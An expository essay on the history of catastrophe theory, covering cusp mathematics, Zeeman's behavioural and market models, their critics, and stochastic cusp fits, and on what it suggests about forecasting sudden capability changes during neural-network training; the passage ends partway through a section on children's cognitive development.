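# What catastrophe theory's history teaches about forecasting sudden changes during AI training

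## What catastrophe theory says, and four kinds of sudden change

Catastrophe theory is a branch of mathematics that classifies the ways a smooth change in a system's conditions can produce a sudden change in its state. The French mathematician René Thom developed it in the 1960s. Christopher Zeeman named it and, in the 1970s, applied it to subjects as different as buckling beams, prison riots and stock-market crashes. These applications drew heavy criticism. The theory is part of the wider study of bifurcations, which machine learning researchers now draw on to explain why a neural network can abruptly gain an ability or change its behaviour during training.

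Forecasting sudden changes matters in practice because developers test a network at intervals during training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, points out that if a dangerous ability can appear after a little more training, a test that finds no such ability gives limited assurance about the finished network.

### A cusp worked with numbers

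Catastrophe theory deals with systems that move downhill on a function called a potential, much as a ball in thick mud creeps down a slope and stops at the bottom of a valley. For a beam, the potential is its energy. The state variable is the quantity that moves and sometimes jumps. The control parameters are the quantities that someone sets from outside and varies slowly, such as the load on the beam. When the control parameters are held fixed, the system settles into a resting state. A bifurcation is a change in the number or stability of the resting states at a particular value of a control parameter.

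The most used example is the cusp, which has one state variable, x, and two control parameters, a and b. Zeeman, in *Catastrophe Theory* (1976), an article for general readers in Scientific American, lists it with the potential x⁴/4 − bx²/2 − ax. Moving down the slope of that function means that x changes over time at the rate

dx/dt = a + bx − x³

When b = 3 and a = 0, the right-hand side is zero at three values of x: −1.73, 0 and 1.73. The outer two are valley bottoms, and the middle one is the top of the ridge between them. If the system starts in the lower valley and a rises slowly, the valley bottom and the ridge top move towards each other, meet at x = −1 when a reaches 2, and vanish. The only resting state left is x = 2, so a tiny change in a makes x jump from −1 to 2. Lowering a again doesn't reverse the jump until a reaches −2, where the upper valley vanishes. This gap between the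 values of a at which x jumps forward and back is called hysteresis.

A fold, the simplest catastrophe, is the merger of one valley with one ridge, and it needs only one control parameter. The second parameter, b, sets how far apart the two folds are. The folds occur where 27a² = 4b³, which gives a = ±2 for b = 3 and about ±0.38 for b = 1. When b is zero or negative, there is only one valley, and x moves smoothly as a changes. On a plot of a against b, the curve of folds comes to a sharp point, which gives the cusp its name.

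The lower valley flattens before it vanishes. If something nudges *x* slightly away from its resting state, the gap closes at a rate of 3*x*² − *b*, and this recovery rate falls as *a* rises.

| a (with b = 3) | Lower resting state | Recovery rate | Height of ridge above valley |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.73 | 6.0 | 2.25 |
| 1 | −1.53 | 4.0 | 0.78 |
| 1.5 | −1.38 | 2.7 | 0.27 |
| 1.9 | −1.18 | 1.2 | 0.02 |
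| 2 | −1.00 | 0 | 0 |

This fall in the recovery rate is called critical slowing down. Most attempts at early warning rely on it, usually by tracking statistics such as variance that respond to it. But halfway to the fold the system still recovers at two-thirds of its original rate, and much of the decline comes just before the fold. Whether that leaves time to act depends on how slowly the parameter a changes.

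A forecast needs both the potential and some knowledge of how the system moves on it, because the potential alone does not determine where the jump will happen. Zeeman gives two rules for locating the jump. Under the first, the system stays in its valley until the valley disappears, as a mechanical system with friction does, so it jumps at a = 2. Under the second, which physicists call Maxwell's convention, the system moves to whichever valley is deeper, which would put the jump at a = 0 in the worked example. Water ordinarily follows the second rule, boiling and condensing at the same temperature, because its density averages over a huge number of particles. But carefully heated water can pass its boiling point without boiling, which delays the jump again.

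### What Thom's theorem covers

Thom's theorem assumes that a system minimises (or maximises) some potential, that no more than four control parameters govern it, and that the potential is generic, meaning that it is not a special case that the slightest change would destroy. Under those assumptions, every way in which resting states can merge and vanish matches one of seven standard forms, however many state variables there are. With one control parameter, the only form is the fold, and a second parameter adds the cusp. *The Rise and Fall of Catastrophe Theory Applications in Economics* (Rosser, 2003) gives eleven forms for five control parameters and, in general, an infinite number for more than five.

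This result lets someone who knows almost nothing about the inside of a system cut the possible shapes of a jump down to a short list. In *Thom's Catastrophe Theory and Zeeman's model of the Stock Market*, Robbin (2013) states that with two control parameters, and after a smooth change of variables, a generic potential near a resting state looks like an ordinary valley or ridge, a fold or a cusp. A smooth change of variables can shift, stretch and bend the axes, so the threshold of 2 in the worked example could become almost any number. Robbin illustrates this with a toy of Zeeman's, a pivoted disc that two rubber bands pull round. Two models of the toy with different laws for the tension in the rubber count as equivalent, provided that every model in between is generic too, even though the disc may flip at different positions of the hand. The theorem gives only the local shape of a jump,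 so anyone who wants to know the setting or date at which it happens has to measure or derive the potential of the particular system.

The theorem's assumptions also exclude many sudden changes. *Elementary catastrophes underlying bifurcations of vector fields and PDEs* (2023) stresses that Thom's catastrophes concern only the turning points of a potential. Mathematicians have since largely absorbed them into general bifurcation theory. Thom's list does not cover systems that settle into a repeating cycle, and Zeeman conceded that nobody yet knew the rules for jumps between cycles. Even a system that follows a potential can change in ways that no local picture captures. *Associative Memory and Generative Diffusion in the Zero-noise Limit* (2025) describes global bifurcations, which arise from the way paths between resting states cross and can occur with a single control parameter. Zeeman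 nonetheless omitted all the theorem's assumptions when he wrote, incorrectly, that a catastrophe must describe any process in which a continuously changing force has an abruptly changing effect.

### How a network trains, and what could play the part of a control

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training reduces the loss, a number that measures the network's error. For a language model, this is how badly it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Each training step takes a small random batch of examples, computes the gradient, which is how the loss on that batch changes with each weight, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce that loss. Developers save copies of the network during training, called checkpoints. Pretraining is the long first stage, on very large amounts of text. Fine-tuning is a shorter, later stage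 on a narrower set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the network produces answers, a scoring rule or another model grades them, and training makes the highly graded answers more likely.

The loss is the natural candidate for a potential because every step goes roughly downhill, but the fit is loose. Random batches add noise, steps of finite length can overshoot, and in reinforcement learning the network's own answers become its training data, so the loss surface changes as the network learns. A more basic mismatch is that the cusp describes a system resting at a minimum while a control slowly changes, whereas in an ordinary training run the network is still descending and no control needs to be changing.

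In physics, a "phase transition" is a singular change in a large system at a critical value of a parameter such as temperature. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes how the term came to be applied to neural networks, with training time, learning rate (which scales each weight update) or model size in place of temperature. Developers can set the learning rate and model size, whereas training time only measures how long training has run. *Understanding AI from the Inside* explicitly uses the term for any qualitative shift in behaviour or internal structure, whether or not it is discontinuous.

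Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, distinguish the two senses. They call the formal status of the sudden drops in loss seen during training "elusive", whereas a Bayesian phase transition has a definition. Suppose a statistician, instead of training one network, assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights after seeing n examples. Each region of settings has a score, approximately n times its loss plus a measure of its complexity times the logarithm of n, and regions with lower scores get more probability. When n is small, simple regions get the most probability even if they fit badly. As n grows, fit counts for more, and at a critical n most of the probability moves to a more complex region with a lower loss. This is a switch to the deeper valley, much as in Maxwell's convention. Chen and colleagues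 use experiments on very small networks to support the hypothesis that the same switches underlie the drops in ordinary training.

### Four sources of an apparent jump

A curve that stays flat and then rises sharply may reflect a bifurcation, a noise-driven jump between two stable states, fast growth after a long plateau, or a threshold in the scoring metric. These four causes can produce curves that look identical, but they need quite different forecasts.

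Bifurcations offer the best hope of a warning, because a system recovers more slowly from disturbances as it approaches a fold. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011), a paper on sudden climate change, explains that the control parameter must drift much more slowly than the system recovers, which is not guaranteed for a given system. A slow passage through the threshold can also delay the visible change. The paper also describes a sudden change that monitoring thresholds would miss. If the control parameter moves too fast, the system cannot keep up with its valley and ends up on the wrong side of the ridge, even though a stable resting state exists at every moment.

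The delay can be very long in neural networks. *Feature Lottery?* (Yang, 2026) attaches a simple clustering model to a network's internal activity and derives the point at which the cluster centres, which start in one place, become unstable and begin to separate. The threshold is one divided by the largest variance of that activity in any direction. In one small network that learned modular arithmetic, the crossing came within about 40 training steps and the visible reorganisation came thousands of steps later. The threshold is derived from the clustering model's loss, but the network trains on a different loss, so it takes experiments to show that the crossing is related to the network's later behaviour.

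Noise alone can cause a jump. With a = 1.5 in the worked example, the lower valley still exists, but the ridge stands only 0.27 above it, compared with 2.25 at a = 0. A series of random kicks may carry the system over the ridge without any change in a. In this case, we can forecast at most the probability of a jump per unit of time, and slowing down need not occur beforehand, because the valley has not changed. Repeating the run with different random numbers can test for this. If noise is the cause, the jumps should come at widely scattered times.

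A long plateau followed by a rapid rise can occur without a vanishing valley or noise. If a skill u grows at the rate u(1 − u), starting from one-millionth, it takes 11.6 units of time to reach 10 per cent and only 4.4 more to reach 90 per cent, with no change in any control. The system starts near a resting state that was unstable from the outset, and u stays small for a long time even though it is growing exponentially. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) derives plateaus and rapid drops in error for deep linear networks, a simplified kind whose layers only multiply and add. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) finds the same S-shaped curves in deep networks, while comparable shallow ones improve without the initial plateau. Critical slowing down is the wrong signal for such a rise, because no stable state is weakening.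 Measuring u while it is still tiny would give a good forecast, but forecasters would first have to know what u is.

The last source of sudden change is the measurement. Suppose a test asks for a five-digit answer and gives credit only if every digit is right. If errors are independent, a network that gets 50 per cent of digits right scores 3 per cent, one at 70 per cent scores 17, one at 90 per cent scores 59 and one at 98 per cent scores 90, so steady progress on digits produces a jump in the score. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) describe a well-known case in which accuracy on three-digit addition went from 8 per cent in a model with 13 billion weights to 80 per cent in one with 175 billion. The second model is more than thirteen times as large as the first, so the two figures alone cannot show how sharp the rise was. Scores that give partial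 credit smooth out some reported jumps, but not all of them, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, which cites sharp changes in continuous measures and in the loss on single examples.

Something similar can happen inside the network. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) attributes certain visible jumps to a mechanism that grows gradually but changes behaviour only once it is complete enough to use. Several of these sources of sudden change can also act in one run, as in Yang's experiment, where a long plateau follows an early bifurcation.

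### What would count as a forecast

A claim about a sudden change has predictive content if it is fixed in advance, concerns whether, when or at what setting the change will occur, could be proved wrong by events, and does better than a simple baseline. A model can fit a known jump very closely and still have no predictive content. Five questions test for predictive content, and they apply equally to a beam, a lake and a language model.

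A scale of aggression or capability requires interpretation, unlike the height of a beam, so a researcher who has already seen the data can pick the scale on which the jump looks sharpest.

An old criticism of catastrophe theory is that its users assumed a potential instead of deriving one. *Catastrophe Theory for Γ-invariant Unfoldings with Applications to Quantum Many-body Theory* (2024) answers this criticism by deriving its potential from the physical model. Robbin, lacking good formulas for the rubber bands in Zeeman's toy, postulates a convenient potential and acknowledges that this avoids the work of deriving one. An assumed potential is fine for showing the shape of a jump but gives no basis for predicting where the jump will come.

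So far, researchers working on neural networks have usually not forecast sudden changes before they happened. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that in nearly all demonstrations of internal warning signs, researchers first analysed the finished mechanism, then built a measure from it and applied it to checkpoints saved earlier in training. Such a study can show that a warning sign was detectable, but not that anyone would have known to look for it.

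A monitor that gives a false alarm at 1 per cent of checkpoints will produce about ten false alarms over a thousand checkpoints, perhaps for a single real transition. A paper that examines only runs in which a transition occurred, and only the period just before it, can't show how many false alarms the monitor would produce.

An alarm should get credit only for improving on a simple baseline. For a network that developers have trained before, the simplest forecast is that the change will come at the same step as last time. According to the same survey, abilities generally emerge at similar stages across runs that differ only in their random starting point, though some runs differ substantially.

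## Buckling beams, prison riots and stock-market crashes

Catastrophe theory worked best on systems whose energy physicists could already write down, such as a beam under load. But it became famous for its applications to angry dogs, prison riots and stock-market crashes, for which nobody had such a formula. The quarrel in the late 1970s was mainly about whether these models of behaviour could forecast anything.

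### Systems with a known energy

Anyone can check the predictions of Zeeman's rubber-band toy by hand. Zeeman pins a cardboard disc to a board through its centre and attaches two rubber bands to a point near its rim. He fixes the far end of one band to the board and moves the free end of the other by hand. The position of his hand gives the two control parameters, the angle of the disc is the state variable, and the energy stored in the stretched bands is the potential. Over most of the board, moving the hand a little turns the disc a little, but in some places the disc suddenly swings over. Marking the hand's position at every such swing traces a diamond with inward-curving sides and a cusp at each corner.

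When the hand crosses one of these cusps from left to right, the disc barely moves until the hand reaches the right-hand edge, and then it flips. On the way back, the disc doesn't flip until the hand reaches the left-hand edge. Someone who has marked the diamond once can therefore predict where later flips will happen and in which direction. They could also calculate this from the elasticity of the rubber, without marking the diamond.

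Engineers can make similar forecasts for a beam squeezed from both ends and loaded from above. The compression corresponds to b in the cusp equation and the load to a. Below a critical compression the beam has one resting state. Above it, the beam can rest bowed upwards or downwards, and a growing load eventually makes an upward-bowed beam snap down. Leonhard Euler worked out the critical compression in the eighteenth century. For a slender beam with hinged ends it is π²EI/L², where E is the stiffness of the material, I measures how strongly the shape of the cross-section resists bending, and L is the length. An engineer who has never seen a ruler buckle can use this formula to calculate that a steel ruler one metre long, 30 millimetres wide and 1 millimetre thick should buckle at about 5 newtons, the weight of half a kilogram, and that a ruler half as long should take four times as much.

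The cusp also predicts how the load needed to make a beam snap depends on compression. Its folds lie where 27a² = 4b³, so for a symmetrical beam the snapping load grows as the 1.5 power of the excess compression (the amount above Euler's value). Doubling the excess multiplies the snapping load by about 2.8. A smooth change of variables doesn't change this exponent, so an experimenter can test it close to the critical compression without knowing the beam's stiffness.

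The bright lines on the floor of a swimming pool are caustics, places where curved surfaces concentrate light. Thom showed that stationary caustics can have only three kinds of singular point. According to Zeeman, the physicist Michael Berry used more complicated catastrophes from Thom's list to predict new results about caustics and fluid flow, then confirmed them by experiment.

In an overview for Johnson and Lacher's *Catastrophe Theory: State of the Art and Potential Applications* (1983), a report to the US Office of Naval Research, the University of Warwick mathematician Ian Stewart explained why the theory suited physics so well. Physicists start from an established theory and deduce the catastrophes from it. In social science and much of biology, modellers see a jump and suppose that a catastrophe lies behind it. Stewart judged the physicists' methods "successful and sound" and called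 most of the social-science models qualitative and speculative.

### An angry dog and five signs of a cusp

Zeeman's best-known behavioural model concerns aggression in dogs. Its control parameters are rage and fear. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz had proposed reading both from a dog's face, rage from an open mouth and bared teeth, and fear from flattened ears. The state variable runs from retreat through cowering, neutrality and growling to attack. Because the model has no energy to minimise, Zeeman uses likelihood instead and assumes that the dog adopts a locally most likely behaviour. Rage alone makes attack likely, and fear alone makes flight likely. When both are high, the dog may attack or flee but is unlikely to stay neutral. Zeeman infers a cusp from this pattern.

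The model then predicts that an enraged dog will suddenly break off its attack if its fear keeps rising, and that a cowering dog will suddenly attack if its rage keeps rising. It also implies hysteresis, meaning that a dog with a given mixture of rage and fear may attack or cower depending on which emotion came first. But Zeeman gives no scale for either emotion and no value at which the dog's behavior will change. He calls the model phenomenological and writes that "it cannot yet be said to explain the behavior". As a mechanism, he suggests that moods are stable states of the limbic system, a part of the brain involved in emotion.

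A variant about fish that defend nests on coral reefs has more predictive content. The controls are the size of the intruder and the distance from the nest. A fish that meets a larger intruder far from home flees, then turns to fight when it gets close enough to its nest. A fish that meets the intruder at the nest chases it outwards and gives up at some distance. Zeeman makes two predictions that a biologist could disprove by measuring distances: the fish gives up the chase farther from the nest than the point where it turns to fight, and a bigger intruder shrinks both distances.

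Zeeman used examples like these to list five properties associated with a cusp. If a process shows one of them, he advises looking for the other four, and if it shows more than one, he considers it a candidate for description as a cusp catastrophe. Each property can also have other causes.

| Sign | What an observer sees | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Bimodality | Two separate ranges of behaviour under the same conditions | A mixture of two different groups or periods |
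| Sudden jumps | A quick move from one range to the other | Fast growth after a plateau, or a pass mark |
| Hysteresis | Jumps forward and back at different settings | A sluggish system that lags behind its control in both directions |
| Inaccessibility | No lasting behaviour in the middle | A scale with only two grades |
| Divergence | Nearly identical starts with very different ends | Any unstable resting state, such as a ball on a hilltop |

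The rule is easy to satisfy, because three of the signs tend to occur together. A pupil whose marks improve steadily goes from "fail" to "pass" in one exam. The result takes two values, changes suddenly and has nothing in between, yet there is no cusp. Hysteresis is harder to produce without a cusp, but testing for it requires moving the control slowly in both directions, which nobody can do with a war. Its absence doesn't rule out a cusp model either, because Zeeman also uses one for boiling water, which ordinarily shows no hysteresis.

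Zeeman himself applies the signs loosely. He finds bimodality in the stock market because people talk of bull markets and bear markets. He finds hysteresis in international conflict because governments delay before declaring war or surrendering, but a delay alone doesn't show that the path back differs from the path out. His cusp model of war also makes compromise inaccessible when threat and cost are both high. When a party favouring negotiation emerges anyway, he switches to the butterfly catastrophe, which has four control parameters and allows a third stable state. Because he can switch models in this way, a compromise would not count against the approach.

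### A market and a prison

In Zeeman's 1974 stock-market model, the state variable, J, is the rate at which a share index rises or falls. Rosser describes the two control parameters as the excess demand of fundamentalists, F, and of chartists, C. Fundamentalists buy shares that are cheap relative to their true value and sell those that are expensive, while chartists follow trends. When C is small, J varies smoothly with F. Once C passes the cusp point, the market can be either rising or falling at the same F. A boom attracts chartists and raises C, until a modest drop in demand pushes the market over the edge of the upper sheet of the model's surface and prices crash.

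Because the cusp is symmetric, it should also produce upward crashes, in which a falling market abruptly turns into a booming one, but markets usually recover slowly. Zeeman explains this by feedback. A falling market drives speculators out, which lowers C, their share of the market, and lets prices recover gradually around the back of the cusp. The explanation is plausible, but he added it to fit a known fact. He also claims that crashes are more severe when speculators hold a larger share of the market, which could be tested once someone decided how to measure that share. The model doesn't specify how large the share must be before a crash becomes possible, so an investor could not have used it to predict the date of a crash or the price at which it would happen.

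Zeeman and four colleagues used data to model disturbances in 1972 at Gartree, an English prison. Their control parameters were tension and alienation. Rosser reports that they measured tension by adding sickness, inmates' applications to the governor and welfare visits, and alienation by adding punishment and segregation. They interpreted the scatter of points as showing two cusp surfaces.

Adding up such different things is a substantial assumption. Suppose one week had 12 cases of sickness, 3 applications and 5 welfare visits, and another had 4, 10 and 6. Both score 20 for tension. If applications count double, the scores become 23 and 30, and the second week might be past the edge of the cusp while the first is not. To make a forecast, researchers would have to fix the weights and the edge using the 1972 figures, then apply them to a later year or another prison.

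### The critics and their answers

Héctor Sussmann, a mathematician at Rutgers University, began the attack on catastrophe theory. In *Catastrophe Theory: A Preliminary Critical Study* (Sussmann, 1976), he declared his bias towards the view, associated with the philosopher Karl Popper, that a scientific theory must risk refutation. For that reason he left out nearly all of Thom's own applied work and concentrated on politics, sociology and economics. He and Raphael Zahler followed with an article in Nature in 1977 and longer critiques in 1978. The exchange was bad-tempered. Poston (1978), in *On deducing the presence of catastrophes*, reports that letters to Nature pointed out many errors and misquotations in the 1977 article, and that Zahler's reply introduced some new ones. Poston was not a neutral observer, since he had written a textbook on catastrophe theory with Stewart.

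The complaint that the variables were arbitrary has held up best. Rosser, who defends catastrophe theory in general, accepts most of the criticism of the variables and statistics used for Gartree. Stewart answered that variables are hard to define and measure throughout social science, and that catastrophe theory doesn't change this. That is true, but it doesn't support the Gartree surfaces.

Sussmann and Zahler also objected to spurious numbers. By Rosser's account, they held that qualitative models were sound but useless, while the quantitative ones that might have been useful were badly done. Rosser replies that this describes poor practice, and that fitting a cusp to data is in principle no harder than fitting any other curved surface. He adds that few of the critics seemed aware of the statistical methods Loren Cobb had been developing since 1978. Modellers had no such methods, however,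 at the time of the 1977 article.

A more technical criticism was that any number of surfaces will pass through a given set of points, so a good fit in one region cannot establish the shape of the whole surface. Rosser answers that this is true of every nonlinear model in economics. He is right, but the problem is worse for a cusp because the part of the surface that matters may lie outside the data. In the earlier worked example, a straight line matches the lower resting state to within about 0.01 as a goes from 0 to 1, but the line continues indefinitely and the resting state disappears at a = 2. A researcher whose measurement errors were larger than 0.01 could hardly tell from that range which model was right. Thom's theorem is local, so it does not justify extending the surface.

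Another objection was that nobody had shown that these systems follow a potential. A system with one state variable and fixed controls always does, since any smooth rule for dx/dt is the slope of some function. A system with several interacting quantities may not, because they can drive one another in cycles. In the market model, J feeds back on C and F. In *Can a stochastic cusp catastrophe model explain stock market crashes?*, Barunik and Vosvrda (2009) present Zeeman's defence that J responds to the traders almost at once, while the traders respond to J much more slowly. Fundamentalists, who do research before they buy, may take weeks or months to respond. The defence is weaker for chartists, since they trade on price movements.

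Rosser concedes that the missing potential is a serious problem for many economic applications. He cites some that do have a potential, including models of trade between regions and of general equilibrium, in which supply and demand balance in all markets at once. He also mentions the economist Hans-Walter Lorenz's suggestion that a weaker requirement may be enough, namely a Lyapunov function, which is a quantity that always falls as the system moves, even if not by the steepest path. But a modeller with only a qualitative sketch generally cannot show that such a function exists.

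In 1973 the mathematician John Guckenheimer had raised a different difficulty, which was that many applications treat time as a control variable. In a system that moves downhill on a potential, the resting states depend on conditions that someone could in principle hold fixed, but nobody can hold time fixed. Thom replied that a catastrophe might be part of a larger system that includes time, provided that the larger system intersects it in a suitably generic way. Rosser observes that this would be very difficult to establish in practice, and he agrees that a model with time as an explicit independent variable isn't really catastrophe theory. Guckenheimer's objection also applies to graphs that plot a neural network's ability against the training step.

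Vladimir Arnold, who had extended Thom's classification, objected to claims that the theory was universal, because Thom's seven forms cover only a small part of the possible bifurcations. He also complained of mysticism, with some cause, since Thom had written that the theory favoured a view of the world as a continual battle between archetypes. Rosser thinks Arnold's point about the seven forms refutes only the idea that catastrophe theory answers every question.

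*A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences* (Sussmann and Zahler, 1978) made the most damaging charge. Using a model of war by Carlos Isnard and Zeeman as an example, it argued that the catastrophes in such models only restate that discontinuities exist. It also argued that the models use no deep mathematics and that Thom's theorem is of no use to the modeller. In 1980 Terence Oliva and Christel Capdevielle replied in the journal Behavioral Science that bad applications do not discredit the mathematics. The psychologist Stephen Guastello defended the theory in the same journal a year later, and later applied it to data, including data on the 1987 crash.

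The criticism applies to some models more than others. Unless someone measures the two thresholds, the dog and war models add little to the observation that dogs and governments change course abruptly. The fish model also predicts which of two distances is larger, and the beam model predicts a power law. Both of these predictions depend on a control that someone can measure and move in either direction.

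One criticism that has not held up is Zahler and Sussmann's claim that the stock-market model was unscientific because its chartists lacked rational expectations, meaning that they did not make the best possible use of the available information. Rosser finds this argument silly in retrospect. It reflected the economics of 1977, and models that mix trend-followers with better-informed traders became respectable after the American market fell 22 per cent on 19 October 1987. He considers Zeeman's central idea, that stability depends on the balance between the two groups, vindicated. Later economists adopted this mechanism, mostly without the cusp, but it had not given anyone reason to expect a crash in October 1987.

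In 1983 Thom conceded that the main criticism, of the models' "pragmatic inadequacy", was "in essence well founded". He still defended the theory as a qualitative way of understanding reality and classifying analogous situations, and he rejected the critics' philosophy of science. He wanted a language for describing forms. Someone who needs a warning before a sudden change has to side with Sussmann, who wanted theories that could fail a test.

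Johnson and Lacher, advising the US Navy, reached a similar view in the same year after consulting Zeeman, Stewart and Cobb, among others. They advised against research applying the theory to organisations until someone had shown that it was useful in social science. For the short term, they recommended funding only projects that collected data, named their variables and explained how they would measure them. They considered it a warning sign if a proposal promised to solve major problems with relatively little effort.

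When Rosser looked back in 2003, leading economics journals had hardly mentioned catastrophe theory for a decade. He compares its rise and fall to a speculative bubble in which the price then dropped too far, and he thinks economists should use the theory again where its assumptions hold. One practical use he cites is from 1986, when Carl Walters used a fold model of trout in the Great Lakes to study how to keep catches high without causing a collapse. The trout model is more like the model of the buckling beam than the model of prison riots, because ecologists have equations for how predators and prey multiply.

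### Fitting a cusp to market crashes

Cobb's contribution was to turn the cusp into something a statistician could test. He added random noise to the equation of motion, so that the system wanders around its valleys and occasionally crosses between them. If the controls change slowly compared with the state, the probability of finding the system at a given place settles into a fixed shape. With z as the state variable, shifted and rescaled, that shape is

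probability density ∝ exp(az + bz²/2 − z⁴/4)

The exponent is the cusp potential with its sign reversed, so the potential's valleys become peaks of probability. There are two peaks when a and b lie inside the cusp. With b = 3 and a = 0, each peak is 9.5 times as high as the dip between them. If a is 1 instead, the upper peak is about 31 times as high as the lower one. The researcher writes a and b as weighted sums of measured quantities, and a computer finds the weights that make the observed data most probable.

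This answers the complaint about arbitrary weights, because the weights now come from the data. It also makes it possible to find that a rival model fits better than a cusp. In an early application in 1986, Edwin Fischer and Werner Jammernegg used American figures from 1957 to 1983. Rosser reports that they located the point of a cusp at about 7 per cent unemployment and 7 per cent expected inflation, and described the economy, in retrospect, as having jumped to the upper sheet in 1973–74 and again at the end of 1977.

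Barunik and Vosvrda fitted a stochastic cusp to stock-market data, which they describe as the first such attempt. They reasoned that the crash of October 1987 came from inside the market, while the crash of September 2001 had an outside cause, the terrorist attacks of 11 September. A cusp should therefore fit the 1987 crash well but fit the 2001 crash no better than simpler models. They used daily returns on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, for 1987–88 and 2001–02. In their main tests, the explanatory variables were the trading volume of rising shares divided by that of falling shares, to represent fundamentalists, and the ratio of put options (bets on a fall) to call options (bets on a rise), to represent speculators.

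They compared 16 versions of the cusp with a straight-line model and with a logistic curve, which can rise steeply but never has two values for the same input. The table gives the Akaike information criterion, a score that falls as fit improves and rises with each extra parameter, so lower is better.

| Model | 1987–88 | 2001–02 |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 16 cusps | 629 | 615 |
| Logistic curve | 830 | 499 |
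| Straight line | 1,334 | 1,531 |

Twelve of the 16 cusps beat the logistic curve in the 1987–88 data, but none did in the 2001–02 data. A separate test put the probability of at least one bifurcation point at 75 per cent for the earlier period and 26 per cent for the later one, figures that Barunik and Vosvrda call statistically not so strong. This was a fairer test of the cusp than the one at Gartree, because the cusp could have failed on the 1987–88 data and did lose on the 2001–02 data. It also shows the weakness of the five signs. Both periods had a sudden fall and two peaks in the smoothed distribution of returns, so Zeeman's rule would have made both candidates for a cusp. The peaks also depended on the analysts' choices, since Barunik and Vosvrda explain in a footnote that they picked the degree of smoothing so that the two peaks would be visible.

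The details give less support to Zeeman's account of the crash than the overall scores do. The four cusp models that did worse than the logistic curve in 1987–88 are the four that leave out the ratio of rising to falling volume. In a larger model with five variables, removing that ratio cuts the variation explained from 76 to 39 per cent, while removing the options ratio makes almost no difference. But the options ratio represents speculators, whom Zeeman held responsible for instability. The volume ratio is almost another measure of the day's return, because when nearly every share falls, nearly all the trading is in falling shares. A model that uses the same day's volume to explain a crash gives no advance warning of it.

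Cobb's method also assumes a constant level of noise, while real markets alternate between calm and turbulence. Mixing calm and turbulent days can distort the distribution of returns whether or not there is a cusp. *Realizing stock market crashes* (2013) deals with this by dividing each day's return by a measure of that day's volatility before fitting the cusp. On half-year samples, the cusp again explained the 1987 crash very well. For the 2008 crash, it fit better than a straight line, but its fit could not be distinguished from that of a logistic curve. The paper tentatively attributes this weaker result to the crash having an outside cause, the collapse of the housing bubble. That inference is risky, because if a good fit means that a crash came from within and a poor fit means that it came from outside, no crash can count against the theory unless someone classifies its cause beforehand.

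All these fits described data from crashes that had already happened. Barunik and Vosvrda conclude that the usefulness of the cusp for early indication of crashes "still remains to be answered". A researcher could test this with their equations by estimating the weights from data up to, say, the end of 1986 and then freezing them. On each later day, the researcher would calculate a and b from only the previous day's figures and raise an alarm if they fell inside the cusp. A crash is possible there, but a market might stay inside the cusp for months without one. The researcher would have to count those months as well as the crashes, and then compare the result with a simple alarm based on recent volatility.

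## Children's learning and a neural network from 1989

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget held that children's thinking develops in stages, with an abrupt change from each stage to the next. Charles Brainerd objected in 1978 that nobody could test this, because a discontinuity looks the same as a continuous acceleration (recounted in Raijmakers and Molenaar, 2004, *Modeling developmental transitions in adaptive resonance theory*). To address this objection, Van der Maas and Molenaar (1992), in *Stagewise cognitive development*, used catastrophe theory to derive criteria that a real stage transition should meet, including spurts in development, two peaks in the distribution of test scores and more variable answers during the transition.

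### Why a steep curve is not enough

The cusp equation from the first section, dx/dt = a + bx − x³, illustrates Brainerd's worry. When b = 0, the only resting state is the cube root of a, which moves from −0.46 to 0.46 as a goes from −0.1 to 0.1. That would look like a jump on most graphs, but if an experimenter stops a at 0.01, x settles at about 0.22. When b = 3 and a has just passed 2, x has no resting place between the old valley and the new one, so it carries on to about 2 even if a is stopped there. Han van der Maas draws the same distinction in his textbook *Complex systems research in Psychology*. A record of the state over time may look identical in the two cases, but holding the control fixed tells them apart.

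In 1981 Robert Gilmore listed eight signs of a catastrophe, now called catastrophe flags. Five match Zeeman's signs: sudden jumps, bimodality, inaccessibility, hysteresis and divergence. The other three appear near the edge of the cusp, where fluctuations grow (anomalous variance), a small push has a larger effect (divergence of linear response), and recovery takes longer (critical slowing down). Zeeman used his signs to pick out candidates for a cusp model, whereas van der Maas and Molenaar treated each flag as a separate test that the model could fail.

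Van der Maas and Molenaar accept in *Catastrophe analysis of discontinuous development* (1995) that fast continuous growth can also produce two of the flags, a sudden jump and two peaks. They give more weight to the other flags, above all hysteresis and divergence.

An experiment in van der Maas's textbook shows how to test for inaccessibility. The researchers suspected that participants in a quick word-recognition task either guess, and get 50 per cent right, or respond more slowly and get nearly everything right, with no stable state in between. They therefore gave the highest rewards for being right 75 per cent of the time. Participants reached 75 per cent by switching between guessing and careful answering, as the researchers had predicted.

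### Pouring water and rolling clay

In a conservation task, someone pours liquid from one of two identical glasses into a glass of a different width and asks a child which glass now holds more. Young children choose the glass with the higher level, while older children understand that pouring doesn't change the amount.

Van der Maas and Molenaar modelled this change as a cusp. The state variable is the child's score, and the control parameters are how misleading the glasses look and the child's cognitive capacity. When both are high, a child could be in either state. The model predicts, for example, that giving children a second task could make them return abruptly to their earlier answer. But van der Maas and Molenaar called their choice of control parameters preliminary and had not fitted the model to measurements of them, so the model did not forecast when a particular child would change.

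To look for jumps, van der Maas and Molenaar put computers in four classrooms and tested 101 children, aged 6 to 10, in 11 sessions over seven months. Thirty-one children gave both kinds of answer at some point, and 24 of these improved sharply between two sessions, within about three weeks. When they lined up the 24 records at the moment of improvement, a single step explained more of the variation than a sixth-degree polynomial. This alignment favours the step, because it puts every child's sharpest rise in the same place. They say that the result does not rule out fast continuous growth, because the sessions may have been too far apart. One child changed during a pause of about 30 seconds within a session.

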